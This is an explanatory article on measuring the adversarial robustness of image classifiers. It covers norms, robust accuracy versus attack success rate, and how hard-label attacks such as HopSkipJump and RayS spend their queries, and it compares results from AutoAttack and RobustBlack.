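# Hard-label attacks and the measurement of model robustness

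## What a robustness figure measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often it still answers correctly. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sends inputs and sees only the model's final decision, without confidence scores or access to the internals, and can usually send only a limited number of inputs. The resulting percentage depends on the model, but also on what the attacker could see, how many inputs were allowed, how far each input could change and how well the attacker searched. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the vocabulary comes from there.

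### The panda and the gibbon

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a picture, the numbers are brightness values, three per pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. A picture from ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes, typically has 150,528 when it reaches the network. The network computes a confidence score for every class and returns the class with the highest score.

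The field's standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). A human viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart.

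The altered copy is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The right answer must stay the same, and here the picture still shows a panda. The change is often invisible, but the definition doesn't require it to be, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that this is often misunderstood.

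Such a small change to each value can have a large effect because the effects add up. For each value, the network's gradient (the rate at which its error changes as that value changes) gives the direction that increases the error, and Goodfellow and his co-authors moved every value in that direction at once. In a linear model with *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, shifts of size ε chosen this way move the output by ε*mn*. With 150,528 inputs and an ε of 0.007, that is about 1,054 times the average weight. The effects of random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

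Any statement about "small" changes needs a rule for measuring size, and the usual rules are norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula, in which *v* is the list of changes:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 or 2 gives L1 and L2. L∞ is the limit as *p* grows, and L0, though named the same way, is a count of the values that changed. The table applies all four measures to the change made to the panda image, assuming it moved all 150,528 values, and to a different change that moves a single value by a full unit.

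| Norm | What it measures | Panda, every value moved by 0.007 | One value moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 150,528 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | about 1,054 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | about 2.7 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.007 | 1 |

The panda's change is tiny compared with the single altered value when measured by L∞, but a thousand times larger when measured by L1. A perturbation limit therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper names its norm, and sometimes the name isn't enough. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of values, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colours change. This would reduce the panda's count from 150,528 to 50,176.

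Goodfellow and his colleagues had the network's weights and could compute the gradient, which makes theirs a white-box attack. Most real attackers have less access, and *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 published attacks by how much the attacker has. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the confidence scores but not the weights, and can tell whether a trial change has lowered "panda" from 57.7% to 57.6%. In a hard-label attack, the attacker gets only the label "panda" in both cases, so the reply shows no progress until the label changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered picture on a substitute network and then tries it on the target, in the purest case without having sent the target anything beforehand. Other cases fall in between, such as a service that returns scores for only its top few classes.

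The access model covers what the attacker can see and whether the attacker can query the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the threat model as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here, that means the access model plus a goal, a query budget and a perturbation limit. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label, such as "gibbon" (a targeted attack).

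### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a test set has *N* images, where image *x*ᵢ has the correct label *y*ᵢ, and *f* is the classifier. Robust accuracy at limit ε is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change δ:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}}{N}$$

"Every allowed change" includes no change at all, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states equivalently that the error under attack is never below the ordinary error, and that the two are equal when ε is zero.

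Attack success rate, or ASR, usually has a smaller denominator. It leaves out the images that the model got wrong before the attack began. If *A* is clean accuracy and *R* is robust accuracy under the attack, then:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{A-R}{A} = 1-\frac{R}{A}$$

A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy on 1,000 images classifies 800 correctly without an attack and 400 correctly under attack. The attack succeeds on 400 of the 800 images that the model originally classified correctly, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%. Under attack, the model is wrong on 600 of all 1,000 images, so its error rate is 60%. Subtracting the ASR from 100% therefore overstates robust accuracy by ten percentage points.

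According to Suya and colleagues, the evaluations in their survey count correctly labelled images. However, Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that some papers accept any altered input whose label differs from the original's, whether or not the original label was right. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives a formula of this kind, which measures the share of all images whose prediction changed. On the 1,000 images above, an attack that skipped the mislabelled ones would score 40% by that formula, a third number from the same run.

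The paper's own results show how hard it is to work backwards to clean accuracy. For one ResNet-50, a common image network, it lists a robust accuracy of 34.96% and an ASR of 43.84% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If the ASR counts only correctly classified images, clean accuracy is about 62%. If it counts all images, as in the formula, clean accuracy could be anything up to about 79%, the sum of the two figures.

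Djilani and colleagues prefer ASR because robust accuracy combines how good the model is with how well it resists attack, and they want to measure only the resistance. That is fair when a paper studies an attack, but ASR works less well for choosing a model. A model with 40% clean accuracy and 36% robust accuracy has an ASR of only 10%, while one with 90% and 60% has an ASR of 33%. The second model looks worse by ASR but gives far more correct answers under attack.

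### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change to an input, and there are too many to try. If each of the panda image's 150,528 values could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3 to the power of 150,528 candidates, a number with more than 71,000 digits. There is no general shortcut either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling does not help much, because failures may be very rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

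So testers search, and they report the share of images on which the search failed. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, because the tester has an altered image that the model gets wrong. If an attack fails, such an image may not exist within the limit, or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

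A low robustness figure is therefore more trustworthy than a high one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That zero is exact for the images tested, because accuracy can't go any lower. A reported 60% could be correct, but the true figure could also be 45% or even zero.

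Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened confidence scores of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, which found adversarial examples against the same defence for 100% of the images they tried. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them.

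Hard-label attacks can also overestimate robustness. RayS was among the best of these attacks when Croce and colleagues compared leaderboards, but the robust accuracies it produced still tended to be too high, even compared with those in the defences' original papers.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They prove mathematically that no change within ε can alter the model's label for a given image, and the bound is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. These bounds are sound, but Croce and colleagues describe them as often far too low, especially for models not trained for certification. For most networks, the only close estimate comes from attacks, which can err only by overestimating robust accuracy.

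### A fixed limit or a smallest distance

Robust accuracy needs an ε. The alternative is to drop the limit and look, on each image, for the smallest change that makes the model err. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness in roughly this way, as the average size of the smallest change that flips the label. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, with *D* for distance and *x′* for the altered input, the version that counts errors against the true label is:

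$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} D(x,x')\ \right]$$

Suppose five images have smallest L∞ distances of 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030. The model misclassifies the first image without any attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. At the panda's ε of 0.007, two images survive, so robust accuracy is 40% and ASR is 50%, as in the earlier example. The average distance is 0.0092. The choice of denominator matters here too, because leaving out the misclassified image raises the average to 0.0115 and the median from 0.004 to 0.007. The mean also depends heavily on the one image at 0.030, although how far that image lies beyond 0.007 doesn't matter to an attacker with that limit.

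A list of distances gives more information than a single success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that robust accuracy at any ε can be computed from the list by counting, whereas an attack built for a fixed ε yields a distance only after a binary search over ε, with a fresh run at each step. The upper-bound problem also applies to distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that any distance an attack returns is at least as large as the true minimum, so a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is.

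A paper should not report a success rate without limiting the size of the change, because an attacker free to make any change can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues expect every unlimited attack to reach 100% and treat anything less as a sign of a fault in the attack. They recommend reporting the distance between the original and altered pictures instead. This advice applies directly to hard-label attacks, many of which start from a picture that already has the wrong label and use their queries to reduce its distance from the original.

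### Overstating and understating safety

A robustness figure overstates a model's safety if the search for adversarial examples is weak or if the test excludes options that real attackers have. For instance, a malware author has no reason to keep changes small in any norm, as long as the program still does its damage and evades the detector.

A test can also make the opposite error and understate a system's safety by giving the attacker too much access. It may provide the weights of a model that outsiders can reach only through a web service, or send queries directly to the model and ignore the rest of the system. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion among the constraints on real attackers. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients can need over 100,000 queries. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, one account would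 need more than three months to send that many.

Whether a figure overstates or understates a model's safety depends on the attacker it is meant to describe. Djilani and colleagues ran SignFlip, a hard-label attack, on the same ResNet-50 under the same L∞ limit of 4/255. Its success rate was 4.29%, compared with 43.84% for AutoAttack. The 4.29% figure greatly overstates the model's safety against an attacker who has the weights. It may be about right for an attacker who sees only labels, though the upper-bound argument still applies, since a better hard-label search might break more. The 43.84% figure would probably understate the model's safety if taken as the risk from label-only attackers.

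There is a case for assuming an attacker with more access than a real one might have. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They also observe that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against attackers who see less, but not the reverse. This implication concerns true robustness, however, which a test only estimates. A white-box test can grant too much access, which lowers the robustness figure, and still search badly, which raises it, and the size of each error is unknown.

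Restricting access to a model does not always limit how often an attacker can query it. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave that keeps the weights encrypted. That attacker may see no more than a customer of a web service does, but can make unlimited queries. A robustness figure that assumes the service's rate limit is appropriate for the service but greatly overstates the same model's robustness in the enclave.

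*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) provides a template for a testable claim: 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. For a hard-label attack, the claim must also state the number of queries.

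## How hard-label attacks work and where their queries go

Hard-label attacks on image classifiers first go to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible pictures where the model switches from one label to another, and search from there. Queries near the boundary are the most informative because a hard-label reply shows no progress until the label changes. A tiny move from a point on the boundary can flip the label, and which moves flip it depends on which way the surface faces.

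*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) fits most of these attacks into one scheme. The attacker finds any picture the model gets wrong, however far from the original, and locates the point between the two where the label changes. The attacker then slightly alters the direction from the original, looking for one in which the label changes sooner. Repeating this shrinks the change to the picture until it falls within ε or the query budget runs out.

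### Checking a point and measuring a distance

The scheme needs only two operations. A point check spends one query to learn whether the model errs at a given distance from the original in a given direction. A distance measurement spends several queries to learn how far away the boundary is in that direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write this distance as:

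$$g(v) = \min\{\,r > 0 : f(x + r v) \neq y\,\}$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and *v* a direction of length 1. The lowest value of *g* over all directions is the smallest distance at which *f* misclassifies the picture, which a robustness test without a fixed ε tries to find.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) turned the hard-label attack into the problem of minimising this function. A label jumps from one class to another, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, whereas *g*(*v*) usually changes gradually as *v* turns. In the paper's example with gradient-boosted decision trees, the distance to the boundary is continuous even though the model's output changes in steps and has no useful gradient.

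Attackers usually measure *g* by binary search. Suppose the model labels the original correctly and errs on a picture of random noise, and call the distance between them 1. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the model errs there too, the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5, and otherwise it lies between 0.5 and 1. Each further query halves the interval, so 10 queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original length. Reaching a precision of η takes about log₂(1/η) queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that many attacks use an η of around one in a thousand.

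A binary search finds a place where the label changes, but there may be a closer one. Suppose the model errs at distances between 0.2 and 0.3 and again from 0.6 onwards. The query at 0.5 returns the correct label, so the search discards everything below 0.5 and ends at 0.6. The true value of *g* is 0.2, so the measured distance is three times the true one and overstates the model's robustness. Cheng and colleagues' starting procedure reduces this risk by moving outwards from the original in small equal steps until the label changes, and only then running a binary search. With steps of 0.01, reaching 0.2 would take about 20 queries before the binary search began.

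### Boundary Attack: a random walk

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack and presented it as the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks and natural images. The attack uses only point checks. For an untargeted attack, it starts from a picture of random pixel values, redrawn until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, it starts from a picture that the model assigns to the target class.

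In each round, the attack first takes a random sideways step, which keeps the picture at the same distance from the original, and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It keeps the new picture if the model still errs and otherwise goes back to the old one. If it keeps a picture at distance *r* in direction *v*, then *g*(*v*) is at most *r*.

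The attack adjusts both step lengths. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the label wrong. When far fewer do, the step is too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attack shortens it. When half or more do, the attack lengthens the step. The inward step grows and shrinks with its success rate, and the attack has converged once that step is almost zero.

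Progress is slow because each successful step brings only a small gain. With inward steps of 1%, halving the distance takes 69 successful steps, and a failed step only helps adjust the step length. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image before the attack converged on a ResNet-50, although the changes became hard to see much earlier. When they ran the attack ten times on one image, it settled at two different adversarial examples, at similar distances from the original. A walk of this kind finds a local minimum, which may differ between runs.

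### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack discards most of what a failed step could have taught it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. From a point on the boundary, their attack tries *B* tiny random moves *u*₁ to *u*_B, and records *z* = +1 for each move after which the model errs and *z* = −1 for each move after which it is right. It then averages the moves, with the sign of each reply attached:

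$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} z_b\,u_b$$

A picture made up of only two numbers shows why this works. Suppose the boundary is a diagonal line with the wrong labels above it and to its right, and the attacker tries one move right, one up, one left and one down. The replies are +1 for the right and up moves and −1 for the left and down moves. Multiplying each move by its reply reverses the left and down moves, so the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points straight across the boundary into the region of wrong labels.

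One update of HopSkipJump then goes as follows:

1. A binary search towards the original brings the current picture to the boundary.
2. A batch of point checks gives the estimate above.
3. The attack steps in the estimated direction. Its first try at the *t*-th update has a length equal to the current distance divided by √*t*, and it halves this length until the model errs.
4. The next binary search pulls the picture back towards the original.

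The third step briefly moves the picture further from the original, but the line back usually meets the boundary at a closer point than before. The steps stop helping once the line from the original crosses the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues prove that the updates converge to such a point, under assumptions that include two classes, a smooth boundary and access to the exact gradient. The proof doesn't cover the noisy gradient estimate that a hard-label attacker has to use. There may also be a closer point elsewhere on the boundary.

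The binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so more than half of the replies are +1, which adds noise to the average. Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the mean reply from every reply before averaging.

With 100 checks for the estimate and 10 queries for the binary search, an update takes 110 queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows about nine updates. The published attack makes fewer because it uses 100√*t* checks for update *t*, to make later estimates more accurate. The first five updates use 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 checks, a total of 838 before counting the binary searches, and a sixth would exceed the budget. The published attack also uses a finer binary search. Its L2 threshold is *d*^(−3/2), where *d* is the number of values in the picture, so each search takes about 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet.

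### Opt, Sign-OPT, RayS and ADBA: searching over directions

Opt, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, tries to lower *g* directly. It measures the distance in the current direction and in a slightly different one, *v* + β*u*, where *u* is a random vector and β is 0.005. The difference between the two distances, divided by β, estimates how steeply *g* rises or falls along *u*. A single comparison is very noisy in high dimensions, so Opt averages 20 of them, turns *v* in the direction that lowers *g*, and tries several step lengths to find the best one. At 10 queries per measurement, the 20 comparisons take about 200 queries, so 1,000 queries allow fewer than five updates.

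Sign-OPT uses a single query to test whether the boundary is closer in a neighbouring direction than in the current one. Suppose the boundary is at distance 5.00 in the current direction and 4.98 in the neighbouring one. Opt would run a whole binary search to find the 4.98. Sign-OPT queries only the point at distance 5.00 in the neighbouring direction, and if the model errs there, the boundary must be closer. The query reveals whether *g* falls, but not by how much. According to Liu and colleagues, Sign-OPT typically tries 200 directions per update, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that the resulting estimate has a higher variance than Opt's. The calculation is almost the same as HopSkipJump's, except that Sign-OPT varies the direction from the original while HopSkipJump varies the point on the boundary.

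RayS restricts the directions it searches instead of estimating slopes. In each direction, every value of the picture moves up or down by the same amount, so the direction can be written as a list of *d* plus and minus signs. This suits the L∞ norm, because once one value has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε doesn't increase the distance. RayS starts with every sign positive and measures the distance. It then flips the signs in one half of the picture and uses a single query to check whether the model errs at the shortest distance found so far. If it does, RayS keeps the flip and measures the new, shorter distance. Otherwise, it undoes the flip. After trying both halves, it repeats the process with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

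ADBA follows the same hierarchy but uses fewer queries to compare candidates. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately and checks both candidates at the current distance. If the model errs on only one, ADBA keeps that candidate. If the model errs on both, ADBA lowers the distance step by step until one candidate no longer causes an error or it reaches a limit such as eight steps. ADBA only needs to know which candidate is better, and a rough comparison often shows this before a full binary search would have finished.

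Debenedetti and colleagues recorded how five of the attacks used their queries in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. In the table, *n* is the number of random moves or directions per update, and *m* is the average number of measurements used to choose a step length.

| Attack | Operations in one update | Queries used for point checks | Queries used for distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
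| Boundary Attack | *n* + 1 checks | 100% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | *n* checks, 2 measurements | 93% | 7% |
| Opt | *n* + *m* + 1 measurements | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT | *n* checks, *m* + 1 measurements | 77% | 23% |
| RayS | 1 check, then 1 measurement if the flip helps | 36% | 64% |

The 93% for HopSkipJump is close to the 91% that 100 checks and a 10-query search would give. For RayS, if a measurement takes 10 queries, the shares suggest that about one flip in six helped. At that ratio, a budget of 1,000 queries allows about 360 flips, enough to get partway through the eighth level. A block at that level still contains 588 of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values, so few attacks with this budget would come close to adjusting single pixels.

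### What blind guessing would cost

All of these attacks rely on some regularity in the model, and Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows why. Imagine an attacker who draws lists of plus and minus signs at random, hoping for one that roughly matches the gradient. The measure of the match is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To have a probability of at least 1 − *q* of drawing a list with a similarity of ζ or more, their theorem asks for this many samples:

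$$m \ge -\ln(q)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}, \qquad C \ge 1$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, *d* is 3,072. With *C* = 1, a modest target of ζ = 0.1 and a probability of 50%, the formula gives 0.693 × e^30.72, or about 1.5 × 10¹³ samples. The paper prints this as "1.5^13", evidently a misprint, since that equals only about 195.

The formula also seems to overstate how many samples the attacker needs. An earlier line of the proof limits the chance that a single draw succeeds to e^(−*d*ζ²/2), but the last step drops the ½ from the exponent. With the ½ restored, the attacker needs at least 3.2 million samples. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, so that a random draw's similarity to it follows a bell curve, the number is about 46 million. That is far below 10¹³ but still far more than an attacker with a few thousand queries can draw. For an ImageNet picture, even the corrected calculation gives more than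 10³²⁶ samples.

HopSkipJump's averaging needs far fewer checks than random guessing. Near a flat boundary, the expected similarity between its estimate and the true direction is roughly √(2*B*/π*d*), where *B* is the number of checks and *d* is the number of values in the picture, as long as the result is small. On CIFAR-10, 100 checks give a similarity of about 0.14, and about 50 are enough to reach 0.1, which would take millions of random guesses. Averaging is more efficient because it uses every reply, while random guessing keeps only the best draw. For a given similarity, the number of checks grows in proportion to *d*, while the number of guesses grows exponentially.

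Even proportional growth requires many checks. On ImageNet, 100 checks give a similarity of only about 0.02, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,400. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries but needed fewer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values per picture. They suspected that input size and the smoothness of the boundary were responsible.

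RayS and ADBA simplify the problem by assuming that neighbouring pixels should move in the same direction. They need some such assumption because a yes/no reply gives at most one bit of information, so a thousand replies can't determine all 3,072 signs for a CIFAR-10 image. An attack can often succeed with only some of the signs correct. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of gradient values produced success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

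Their own measurements suggest that this assumption is only partly correct. Among the 2% of pixel values with the largest gradients, runs of equal signs averaged about one value in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers, a newer type of image model. Flipping a whole block therefore mixes helpful and harmful changes, which partly cancel out.

Liu and colleagues also argue that RayS approaches the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step white-box attack that Goodfellow and his co-authors used on the panda. They assume that RayS picks nearly the best block at each level, which may not hold for a given image. FGSM is also a fairly weak standard. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, its median squared L2 distance was about 13 times that of DeepFool, a multi-step gradient attack.

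### Where the attacks break down

An attack that starts from a poor point can use up most of its query budget or get stuck in a bad local minimum. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason their targeted attacks did so much worse than their untargeted ones. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median L2 distance was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones. Targeted attacks are harder anyway because only one wrong label counts, but these also had to start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

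Liu and colleagues designed DPAttack to find better starting points for untargeted attacks. It analyses the picture by spatial frequency, adds more noise at the frequencies where the picture varies most, and uses the signs of the result as its first direction. Generating this direction requires no queries. On a ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in these directions, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction.

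A closer start doesn't help every search, however. Liu and colleagues combined several starts with ADBA's block-by-block search on a WideResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. With 500 queries, ADBA's own all-positive start succeeded on 45.0% of images and DPAttack's full starting procedure on 37.0%. When they switched to DPAttack's search, which flips groups of pixels that match the pattern of the starting direction, DPAttack's starting procedure succeeded on 50.5%. The tests used 200 images, so the eight-point difference between the two starts under ADBA's search is 16 images. ADBA's fixed blocks seem to have broken up the pattern that made DPAttack's start useful.

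Noisy replies do the most damage to binary search. One false reply makes the search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and no later query can recover it. Chen and colleagues saw this with region-based classification, a defence that labels an input by a majority vote over random points around it, so that replies near the boundary vary. HopSkipJump was unstable until they raised the search threshold to 0.01, which stops the search after about seven queries. HopSkipJump's averaging step is less sensitive. If a random 10% of the replies are wrong, the estimate keeps 80% of its signal, and the attacker can make up the loss with about 56% more checks. RayS has no such protection, because it accepts or rejects each flip on a single reply.

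Chen and colleagues note that all these attacks share the weakness of needing to query the model close to its boundary. A system could limit such queries, or answer "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low. The boundary would then become a wide band, and a reply from inside it would give the attacker little information about which direction to move.

An attack can also do badly because the test uses a norm it wasn't built for. The Boundary Attack keeps its sideways steps at a constant Euclidean (L2) distance and then shortens that distance, which does not directly reduce the largest change to any one value (the L∞ distance). Chen and colleagues found that it did not work for minimising L∞ distance. RayS has the opposite problem because it moves every value by the same amount, so an L∞ distance of 0.05 on ImageNet corresponds to an L2 distance of up to 19.4. HopSkipJump has a version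 for each norm, and its L∞ version uses only the signs of the estimated direction.

Even the right attack in the right norm can give very different results when different groups run it. Chen and colleagues report that untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images fell within that distance. Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 with the same budget and a much looser limit of 0.05, and it succeeded on only 21.0% of images. The two groups may have used different trained weights and certainly used different images. A gap this large could also come from the settings or the code, in which case the 21.0% reflects that particular run more than what a hard-label attacker could do to the model.

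## How the attacker's access changes the figure

Most published robustness figures for image classifiers are for an attacker who has the model's weights. The same model usually gets a higher figure against attackers with less access. Part of that increase can be real protection, but part may come from a smaller query budget or a weaker search.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual test for an attacker with full access to the model is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth, the Square Attack, uses only its scores.

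Two of the gradient attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an L∞ limit, PGD moves every value of the picture a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and repeats. The tester must choose the step length, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD, the version in AutoAttack, sets the step length automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points, first after 22 of 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step length and returns to the picture with the highest error so far.

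The two versions measure error differently. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other compares the raw score of the correct label, *z*_y, with that of a chosen wrong label, *z*_t, and divides the gap by the spread of the top scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎, *z*₍₃₎ and *z*₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the top four scores are 10 for "panda", 7 for "gibbon", then 4 and 2. With "gibbon" as the target, the formula gives −3/7. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's decisions nor this value. But it makes the cross-entropy gradient practically zero, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow (a simple case of gradient masking).

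The third gradient attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The Square Attack picks random square patches of the picture, shifts their pixel values up or down as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if it moves the model's scores towards an error.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Three of the attacks use gradients, in runs of 100 steps. The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD makes one run, while the other Auto-PGD version and FAB make nine each, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. That comes to 1,900 gradient steps per image. An Auto-PGD step takes one forward pass, equivalent to a query, and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The fourth attack, the Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 more queries.

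Croce and Hein ran this test on 49 models from published defence papers, using the same settings for every model. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. They recommended it as a minimum test for any new defence, and the RobustBench leaderboard ranks entries by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On the ImageNet leaderboard used below, the L∞ limit is 4/255.

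AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses it on 1,024 validation images per model, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built a different set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one improved the result most per extra step. Their set beat the best known evaluation for 29 of the 45 top leaderboard defences they tested.

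### What RobustBlack measured

In RobustBlack, Djilani and colleagues attacked nine models from the ImageNet leaderboard, ranked between 1st and 21st, without using their weights. Every attack was untargeted and used an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 5,000 of the validation images that RobustBench uses. Ten of the 14 attacks were transfer attacks. Two more, BASES and TREMBA, combine substitute networks with queries to the target. The other two were the Square Attack and SignFlip, a hard-label attack. SignFlip starts from a change that already fools the model, then alternates between shrinking the change and flipping the signs of a few of its values, chosen at random.

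The paper's appendix lists 1,000 queries per image for each of the Square Attack and SignFlip, and about 4,000 for TREMBA. It lists 2,000 "model calls" for BASES, but most of those go to the attacker's own ten substitutes. BASES queries the target once per round for 20 rounds, so its query budget is about 20. The 10 to 150 calls listed for most of the transfer attacks all go to substitutes. Counting all the listed calls as target queries would therefore overstate these attackers' access to the target.

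The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ranked 18th, and for Swin-L, a much larger vision transformer ranked first. The paper reports attack success rates (ASR) and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The other robust accuracies are converted from ASR, assuming it counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. This assumption implies a clean accuracy of about 62% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for Swin-L.

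| Attack used alone | What it sees | ResNet-50: ASR | ResNet-50: robust accuracy | Swin-L: ASR | Swin-L: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | weights and scores | 43.84% | 35.0% | 25.98% | 59.6% |
| Square Attack | scores | 16.05% | about 52% | 8.65% | about 74% |
| SignFlip | label only | 4.29% | about 60% | 1.65% | about 79% |

A tester who used only SignFlip would report about 60% robust accuracy for the ResNet-50, the same as the top-ranked model's score under AutoAttack. The same figure could therefore appear in two papers for models 17 places apart on the leaderboard.

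The transfer and hybrid attacks succeeded even less often here, on at most 3.6% of images against the ResNet-50 and 1.3% against Swin-L. Most of these attacks work well on ordinary models, though. On a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%.

### Separating access from budget and search

Hiding the weights and scores may not explain the whole drop from 43.84% to 4.29%, because the two rows differ in more than access. AutoAttack combines four attacks, whereas SignFlip is a single attack. AutoAttack's standard settings also give its Square Attack 5,000 queries, five times as many as the separate Square Attack had in RobustBlack.

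Combining attacks probably explains little of the gap on models like these. When Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model at the same limit of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 27.7% under the targeted version of Auto-PGD alone and 27.6% under all four attacks.

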